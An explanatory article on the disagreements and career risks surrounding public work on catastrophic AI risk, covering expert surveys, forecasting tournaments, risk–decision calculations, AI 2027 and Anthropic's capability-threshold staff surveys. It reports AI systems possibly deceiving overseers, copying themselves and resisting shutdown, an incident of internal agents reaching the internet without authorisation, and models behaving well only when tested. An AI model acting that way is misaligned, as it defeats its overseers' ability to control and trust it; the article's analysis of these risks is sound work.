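# The politics and career risks of working publicly on contested AI risk issues

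## Who disagrees about AI risk, and what a researcher can lose by speaking

AI risk researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what would prevent it. They work for AI companies, universities, nonprofits and governments, and they disagree about how bad the harms could get, which deserve attention first, and whether new laws would help. The worst outcomes under discussion involve systems that nobody has built yet, so experiments cannot settle the argument. A researcher who speaks in public is offering a judgement that other competent people reject. Large companies and elected politicians have a stake in whose judgement prevails.

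A *frontier AI company* trains the most capable models. The usual examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers a risk, such as a test before release, a limit on who may use a model, or a pause in training. *Catastrophic risk* means the possibility of very large harm, up to human extinction, though writers differ on how large the harm must be.

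For years, mostly specialists argued about AI risk. The dispute became general news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), publicly backed him.

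### The positions

Coxon and Hubinger think that AI may escape human control. The usual argument is that AI systems, which already help with AI research, could become good enough at it to design better successors, which could do the same, until the process moves faster than people can understand or stop. The resulting systems might deceive their overseers, copy themselves to other machines and resist being shut down. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). People who share this concern give very different odds of disaster, often one in ten or more.

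In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a warning that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) summarised their case. Much of their evidence concerns how much AI research is already automated. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but they don't show that people lose control as a result. As evidence of that, the researchers cited an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. Such incidents can also be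 interpreted differently. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed that summer's attacks by runaway models on weak "container" security (the software walls around a running program) and saw no inner drive towards autonomy in the models, according to 董 (2026), in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?").

Other critics say that the harms AI already causes should come first, including biased decisions, lost work, and unreliable systems in places where errors can kill. Branko Marcetic argues this in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). He also claims that overstating what AI can do has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, which would mean that talk of all-powerful machines may itself do harm.

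Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, tried to express the disagreement as a formula, R = H × E × V, where R is risk, H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For extinction, E is every human life after some date in the next decade or so. Benthall grants that this is a lot of exposure, but objects that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is ("AI" covers too much), and that far more mundane losses are far more likely. The first objection seems stronger, because R can't be calculated if nobody can say what H refers to. The second doesn't settle which risk is greater because, as people worried about extinction point out, a huge E can make R large even when H is small.

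*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but spread over decades. They argue that several steps separate a new capability from its consequences. After someone invents a method, others build products on it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws slowly change. In their view, harm arises mostly at the later steps, where ordinary institutions can intervene.

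The Princeton pair concede that this argument works better for jobs than for attacks, because a criminal can use a new tool without waiting for an institution such as a hospital to reorganise. For misuse they rely on a separate claim, developed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that society can become more resilient through measures such as rewards for finding software flaws and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can emerge without even its developers foreseeing them. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains more bluntly that the pair understate AI's impact while denying that they do. The education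 writer Audrey Watters, who is outside that dispute, also objected to the label "normal technology" in a November 2026 talk, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, though they also said their thesis did not depend on this claim. The Anthropic figures from a year later make the claim hard to maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacles that matter lie outside the machine, in factories, laws and habits, and that a better-designed model does not remove them. The real dispute is probably over whether that is true of a system that can act on the world by itself.

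Finally, some people think that regulation is the larger danger. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer advocates "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* describes as governments doing no more than enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards. Supporters point to nuclear power, which they think governments regulated too heavily out of fear. The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* adds the constitutional worry that, because AI systems are code and information, controlling them gives the state power over speech and private enterprise. The interviewer also worries that well-connected firms end up with the benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan share part of this worry. They argue that a government that seriously tried to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to license models and restrict those that anyone can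 download. But they disagree with Thierer about public spending and coordination, and want much more of both.

Party labels are a poor guide to people's views on AI risk. President Trump publicly opposed the calls for regulation in September 2026, as 董 reported, but the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) argued from the right against leaving AI to the market.

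### Who employs them, and who pays

Most AI researchers in the United States work for companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched the publications of 42,000 of them to Census Bureau employment records and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Pay is part of the explanation. In 2021 the top 1% of earners in industry made $1.94 million a year and the top 1% in universities made $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar movement towards top technology firms among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020.

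Newer figures, for people just finishing a doctorate, point the other way. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the growth in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada at 22% between 2022 and 2024, and says that all of it went to academia. In 2024 industry took 62.75% of these graduates, academia 31.59% and government under 5%. The index also says that industry's share "stayed flat", which can't be right if the other numbers are. If industry hired the same number of people out of a total 22% larger, its share fell. Working backwards from 62.75% gives about 77% for 2022, and 77% is the figure that *AI in Academia*, a blog post about the index, gives for that year. So the number stayed flat and the share dropped by some 14 points. (None of these studies counts safety researchers separately, and their habits may differ.)

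Companies also produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, while academia produced one, according to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers released 80 of the 95 without training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims.

Company researchers therefore tend to know the most, but readers also have the most obvious reason to discount what they say. An employee who calls the product safe may be protecting sales, and one who calls it deadly may be advertising its power. Many people read Hubinger's statement as advertising, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story, and Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, writes that "everyone selling you that story is selling you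 something". People had the same suspicion about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year (BNN Bloomberg, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

The listing may explain the timing of some of this, but not the beliefs, which many of these people held long before there were shares to sell. Benthall, who raises the timing, says so too. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) seem about right when they argue, in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, that the executives' motives may be selfish but that dismissing the danger for that reason could still be catastrophic.

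In principle, universities offer more independence. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) lists independent criticism among academia's purposes, but it also describes American universities losing federal money and facing threats of investigation while technology firms court the administration. Computing is also expensive. The largest academic computing grant in US history is worth $457 million over ten years, which BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026) compares to a few weeks of spending by one big cloud company. An academic who needs a company's computers or models has a reason to soften criticism of it, while one who works without them may be accused of not knowing what the newest systems can do.

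Nonprofits depend on donors and grants. Donors who fear catastrophe tend to fund people who share the fear, so critics suspect that a nonprofit would lose the money it needs to survive if it found the danger small. Sceptics have patrons too; Kapoor, for example, is a senior fellow at Mozilla. Public money raises a different suspicion. LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build trustworthy AI, has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Government researchers answer to ministers, who may want strict policy one year and lax policy the next.

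Many people fit more than one of these descriptions. Dawn Song, a co-author of the September warning, is both a professor at Berkeley and a vice president at Meta.

### How an opinion takes effect

Research affects decisions most directly inside a company, where a researcher can test a model and report a problem to the managers who decide whether to release the model, delay it or add a safeguard. Bengio has pointed out that company scientists often notice risks months before the public sees a model. Their opinion can greatly influence the outcome during those months, though hardly anyone outside the company knows what it was.

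Expert testimony is slower and more visible. A legislator asks a researcher to explain a danger or comment on a bill, and the answer can end up in the text of the law or in speeches by the bill's opponents. Briefings serve a similar purpose less formally. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

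In a government evaluation, officials or *outside evaluators* (organisations independent of the developer, such as METR) test a model for dangerous abilities. This brings judgement closer to measurement, but someone still has to choose the tests and decide which scores are alarming. The developer can also refuse access unless a law requires it. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of state power, but they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time.

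A public letter has no legal force, but it puts its signatories' reputations behind a claim. The best-known example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, is one sentence long and says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Because it is so short, people who agree on little else can sign it, but it gives legislators almost nothing to enact.

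### Costs and gains

Company researchers who speak publicly most obviously risk losing their jobs. Academics who move to industry see their earnings rise 63% compared with similar people who change jobs within academia, so going back is likely to mean a large pay cut. Companies also pay staff partly in shares, and those who leave lose any they have not yet earned. Some researchers seem to accept lower pay from the start in return for more freedom. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry posts that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable posts that forbid it.

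People outside the companies have other things to lose. A developer can refuse a critic's next request for early access to a model or its data, which may end an outside evaluator's work. A funder can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. Colleagues may dismiss a researcher who warns about AI risk as a crank, or one who offers reassurance as bought. Lawsuits and demands for documents cost money even when the researcher wins. Strangers with no connection to the dispute can also harass researchers.

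*Retaliation* means punishing someone because they raised a concern. A dismissal or other loss that follows a warning might have happened anyway, and the employer usually has the documents that would show the reason.

Speaking publicly also brings rewards, sometimes large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done; they renamed their newsletter after it and began turning it into a book. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in the same week that his warning made news. The timing doesn't show that he got the seat because of the warning, just as a dismissal after a warning doesn't prove retaliation. Giving up a salary to speak can also make a person more credible, because it is harder to accuse them of speaking for the money. They may also receive donations and new positions.

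### The people nobody hears about

Publicized cases are a biased sample of what happens to researchers who worry about AI risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers have a serious worry, 50 voice it, newspapers report on five, and three of those five lose their jobs. A newspaper reader would put the chance of dismissal for speaking at 60%. The true rate would be 6% if the other 45 kept their jobs and higher if some lost them quietly, but the coverage wouldn't show how much higher. There would be no public record of the 950 who kept silent. Those who speak are also probably not typical, since a Nobel laureate can take risks that someone in a first job cannot.

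Akcigit and colleagues faced a similar problem. Researchers who move from universities to companies publish 65% fewer papers a year, so a study that relied on publications would lose track of them after the move. The team solved this by using employment records, but no comparable records exist for worries that people kept to themselves.

Some of the silence may be a *chilling effect*, in which people keep quiet because they fear punishment, even though nobody has punished them. For example, a researcher sees a colleague dismissed, guesses at the reason, and drops a paragraph from a draft. The researcher may do this even if the guess is wrong, so an employer can chill its staff without retaliating against anyone. Outsiders cannot tell a frightened researcher from one who agrees with the company or has no strong opinion. The Center for AI Safety says that it can be "difficult to voice concerns"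 about the most severe risks, and offered its one-sentence statement as a remedy. This claim is plausible, but it is an organiser's impression. Measuring the effect would require confidential answers from people who stayed silent, or a comparison of what colleagues said before and after someone lost a job.

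## Why experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe

Many AI researchers can state an *extinction probability*, or "p(doom)", which is the chance they give that AI will wipe out humanity. Coxon's resignation brought these numbers to a mass audience. Hubinger put his above 10% for the next decade alone, and Axios reported it alongside older estimates from Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a much wider range, from effectively zero for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions, since "doom" can also mean a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is also no standard method for calculating the number.

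### The 2026 survey behind the headlines

The most quoted recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which the same people answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and read one another's reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

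The experts' estimates were worst for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that are good at things like deception, weapons design or copying themselves. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from these systems by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Eighteen of the 24 risks were at 10% or more in the first scenario, and all 24 were still at 5% or more in the second.

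Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave the higher figure as the chance without mitigation. This is slightly inaccurate, because the first scenario keeps every existing precaution and leaves out only new ones. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) was less accurate. It opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", but Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, *or* more than $100 billion in financial losses, *or* civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy and privacy. By this definition, an expert who expected cyberattacks to cause $150 billion in losses and no deaths was predicting a catastrophe. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

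The 24 figures can't be added up either, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps someone build a bioweapon fits at least two of them). Nobody asked the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was.

Who answered the survey may also have affected its results. The team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of those people, or 20%, completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each result comes from between 34 and 163 people, many of whom presumably chose their specialty because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues concede most of this, and add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes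 higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

Self-selection can have a very large effect on these estimates. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave 5%. The question's wording and the year also differed, so the audience doesn't account for the whole gap. The 12% is best read as the average opinion of people who work on AI risk and were willing to fill in a long survey about it three times.

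### Earlier attempts

The 5% comes from the largest survey of AI researchers so far, led by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. Different respondents saw different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% when it was about humans' *inability to control* AI causing the same outcome. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency.

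Other answers changed just as much with the wording. The combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines beating humans at every task by 2047, but the date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence that even the averages are a poor guide to the truth, though they still think AI researchers are among the best-placed people to guess.

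In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded participants for persuading one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

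In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that opponents carry out together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their continued disagreement. Nor does lack of effort, at least for the sceptics, who put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the worried group.

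The sceptics and the worried group agreed more than you would expect from those numbers. Both put the chance of AI outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. They disagreed about speed. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried participants may not represent worried experts elsewhere, because they were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in the wider effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

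Field's survey was an attempt to find out what lies beneath such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation. The least worried were also the least familiar with the theory of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it at all, which doesn't fit.)

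Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help, but that may be too hopeful. The superforecasters barely changed their views after 80 hours of exposure to the arguments. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so sceptics may be unfamiliar with it because they are sceptical. Safety researchers made up about a tenth of Field's sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, his own.

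By 2025 the first of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. The experts, who worry more, came closer on this question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects tested, and individuals' accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on extinction. Neither group's individual members beat a formula that continued existing trends.

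The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's people, roughly 800 million, within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. These estimates are far lower than the 12% and 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues found for 2030, but the institute's definition requires some 800 times as many deaths and doesn't count financial losses.

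When the institute lowered the threshold to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the superforecasters, who had been the sceptics in the earlier studies, thought an AI accident or attack on that scale more likely (70%) than the experts did (62%). Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether harm on that scale could grow into something that kills hundreds of millions, and about how quickly AI will improve.

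### Four obstacles

*There are no past cases to count.* An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes by similar drivers. Scientists can count small asteroid impacts and extrapolate to large ones, because the physics is the same. No AI has ever wiped out a species like ours, so people reason from other kinds of cases. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. The sceptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes. Both patterns are real, and the one a person chooses largely determines the probability they arrive at.

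*A model's behaviour in tests may not carry over.* *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), by Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulation assumed a world of two rival powers around 1960. Its precise result can't show how a crisis with several nuclear states would develop, or whether any leader would take a machine's advice. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well only in conditions that resemble a test. Evaluators have the same problem with AI's ability to do AI research, which they can partly measure. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, describes "significant disagreement" over what the measurements imply, with some experts expecting an economic transformation and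 others doubting it.

*AI systems change faster than the surveys.* METR estimates the length of software task that an AI model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best result on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the institute's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress in mathematics was even faster. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. By 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues,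 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or help substantially, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them, was proved with AI in November 2026.

The adversarial collaboration suggests that surprises like these will do little to pull the sceptics towards the worried group. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak *crux*, meaning that the participants did not expect it to change their minds much about extinction, whichever way it went. A sceptic can be wrong about how soon AI will prove theorems and still think that killing everyone is very hard.

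*People disagree about what counts as evidence.* The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics mostly didn't. The sceptics have a point, because errors compound. If an argument has five independent steps that are each 80% likely, its conclusion is only 33% likely. But the worried group's own summary, which a reader quoted under the institute's post, began by claiming that survival "requires many things to go right". The two groups therefore disagree about whether catastrophe or survival is the default, and which of them depends on a long chain of events.

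The sceptics wanted a demonstration. One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the group found these abilities, and the other side would be reassured if it found that AI lacked them. Even the best questions of this kind would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average.

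Experts also disagree on much narrower questions than extinction, so it is unsurprising that they disagree about what will happen by the end of the century. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of judgement about AI safety research that uses pairs of research proposals in which experts have labelled the better one. They estimate that a human expert would match these labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

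### From a probability to a decision

An expert who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide what to tell people. That decision involves what philosophers call *inductive risk*, the risk of acting on a wrong scientific conclusion. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Richard Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Any sensible person would make a value judgement here and demand far better evidence for the drug.

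Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. He argued that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because one finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, and no single standard of proof could suit them all.

A small calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a safeguard costs C = $2 billion, and that it would remove a share r = 0.5 of a possible loss L = $100 billion. If p is the probability of the loss, the safeguard saves p × r × L on average. It pays for itself when

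p > C / (rL) = 2 / (0.5 × 100) = 4%.

An expert who puts p at 0.5% expects the safeguard to save $0.25 billion, an eighth of its cost, and advises against buying it. Another expert may agree on every other figure but put p at 10%, expect the safeguard to save $5 billion, and advise buying it. If an official averages the two estimates, the decision depends on which average they use. The ordinary average is 5.25%, which is high enough to justify buying the safeguard, but the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for estimates that differ by large factors, is 2.2%, which is too low.

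This calculation leaves out a lot. It treats the loss as a single known amount of money, but the dispute is about deaths and possibly extinction. If L were $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.04% and both experts would recommend the safeguard. Nobody knows r either. If the safeguard removed only a tenth of the original loss, p would have to be above 20% to justify it, and both would reject it. The formula also treats recoverable and permanent losses as the same, and it doesn't account for the possibility that a company pays the $2 billion while the public bears the risk. A safeguard could also do harm that isn't included in its price, such as delaying a useful medicine or driving customers to a less careful developer.

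Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the experts would only report their probabilities, 0.5% and 10%, and officials would argue about the rest. This is attractive in a democracy because voters can remove officials but not experts. But Rudner had anticipated this proposal and objected to it. Announcing that the probability is 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports 10% rather than 5%, and the evidence for that is incomplete too.

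Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that such choices arise long before anyone calculates a probability. In the dioxin studies she discussed, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Classifying borderline slides as cancerous makes a false alarm more likely but a missed danger less likely. People who test AI models face similar borderline cases, such as a transcript in which a model's false answer might be an attempt to deceive or a mistake. The percentage an official eventually sees depends on dozens of these decisions. Following Jeffrey's advice doesn't keep the expert's values out of the estimate, but it is still useful because a stated probability is easier to question than "AI is dangerous".

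### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can't justify a probability of extinction by AI to a doubter. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability: counting similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good record with other predictions. Extinction by AI has no similar past events, and nobody has a theory of it comparable to the physics of asteroids. They argue that a forecaster's record can't help with rare events.

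They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event. The other knows it too but never gives an answer below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousand-fold. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. The numbers are this large partly because luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the *same* questions, that luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will ever have, so the argument still holds.

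They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it, and in some circles stating a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They also object on political grounds that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. A ban on releasing open models, for instance, would place definite burdens on particular companies and users.

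Hickman (2024), a product manager at the prediction site Metaculus, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that probabilities are useful for policy even for rare and distant events, and a summary of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well. The summary is right about AI progress, and the mathematics olympiad result is a good example. But this tracking has not worked for extinction so far, because accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions did not show whose long-range view to trust.

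A better reply, I think many officials would recognise, is that doing without a number doesn't remove it from the decision.

 

In the example above, a person would buy the safeguard only if they thought p was above 4%. An official who calls every estimate worthless must still decide whether to buy it, and so acts as if p were above or below 4%. To avoid this problem, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This works for measures that are cheap or have other benefits, but it offers little guidance on an expensive safeguard that is worth having only if the danger is real.

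Lohn proposes changing the question because, he argues, ignorance matters far more than chance with AI, and a single percentage hides it. He gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what he calls *belief* in a star is 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have a star, and its *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might mean that a quarter of the evidence points to it and three quarters points against it. Another expert could give the same 25% with 0.1% certainty for catastrophe, 0.3% against, and 99.6% ignorance.

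Officials could ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. The answers would show whether two experts who put the chance at 0.5% and 10% really disagree or are both mostly guessing, but they wouldn't settle whether to spend the $2 billion.

### AI 2027

Some forecasters have made predictions specific enough that they could soon be proved wrong. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two other colleagues. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster for his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated much of the chatbot boom. Vice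 President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

The team never settled on the date in the title as its forecast. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028, and some of his co-authors' medians were later. In November 2025 he gave a date of around 2030. At the end of that year the team published a new model that put full automation of programming several years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate it. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace.

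Nobody has measured how the missed pace in AI 2027 affected the reputations of Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Critics could easily say that the people who predicted the end of the world had postponed it, which was most persuasive to anyone who knew only the title. Critics could also check the published details. In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind the dates, and the team accepted some of the criticisms and made corrections. Among readers who follow forecasting closely, that exchange probably helped the team's credibility as much as the missed pace hurt it. The team could have avoided the embarrassment by giving only a probability of extinction by 2100, which no result from 2025 could have contradicted.

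## When staff judgement decides a company's safeguards

An AI company's own staff can have more influence on its safeguards than a published forecast such as *AI 2027*, which nobody at the company has to act on. This is because some companies have written policies saying they will add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a *capability threshold*, and someone has to decide whether each new model has reached it. In November 2025 and again in February 2026, Anthropic made that decision partly by asking its employees.

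### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The worry is that such a model could speed up AI research so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working. At that threshold, the policy requires strong security, which Anthropic already had in place, and an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company has made the risk of the model pursuing unintended goals acceptably low.

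Automated tests used to settle whether a model was below the threshold, but they could not do so for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The model scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic had been confident of ruling out the threshold only for scores below 0.6. According to its *System Card* (2025), which describes the model and its tests, the company also surveyed 18 technical staff. Most were among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, estimated how much more productive it made them, and said whether it could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Two called it a near-complete replacement for one, with caveats, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

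Anthropic would consider the threshold ruled out if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its effect on productivity was below three times normal. This rule is lenient, because eight of the 18 participants could have answered yes and the threshold could still have been ruled out. The median estimate was twice normal, but the mean was 3.2 times normal because some people gave very high figures. The company said it would also weigh participants' comments.

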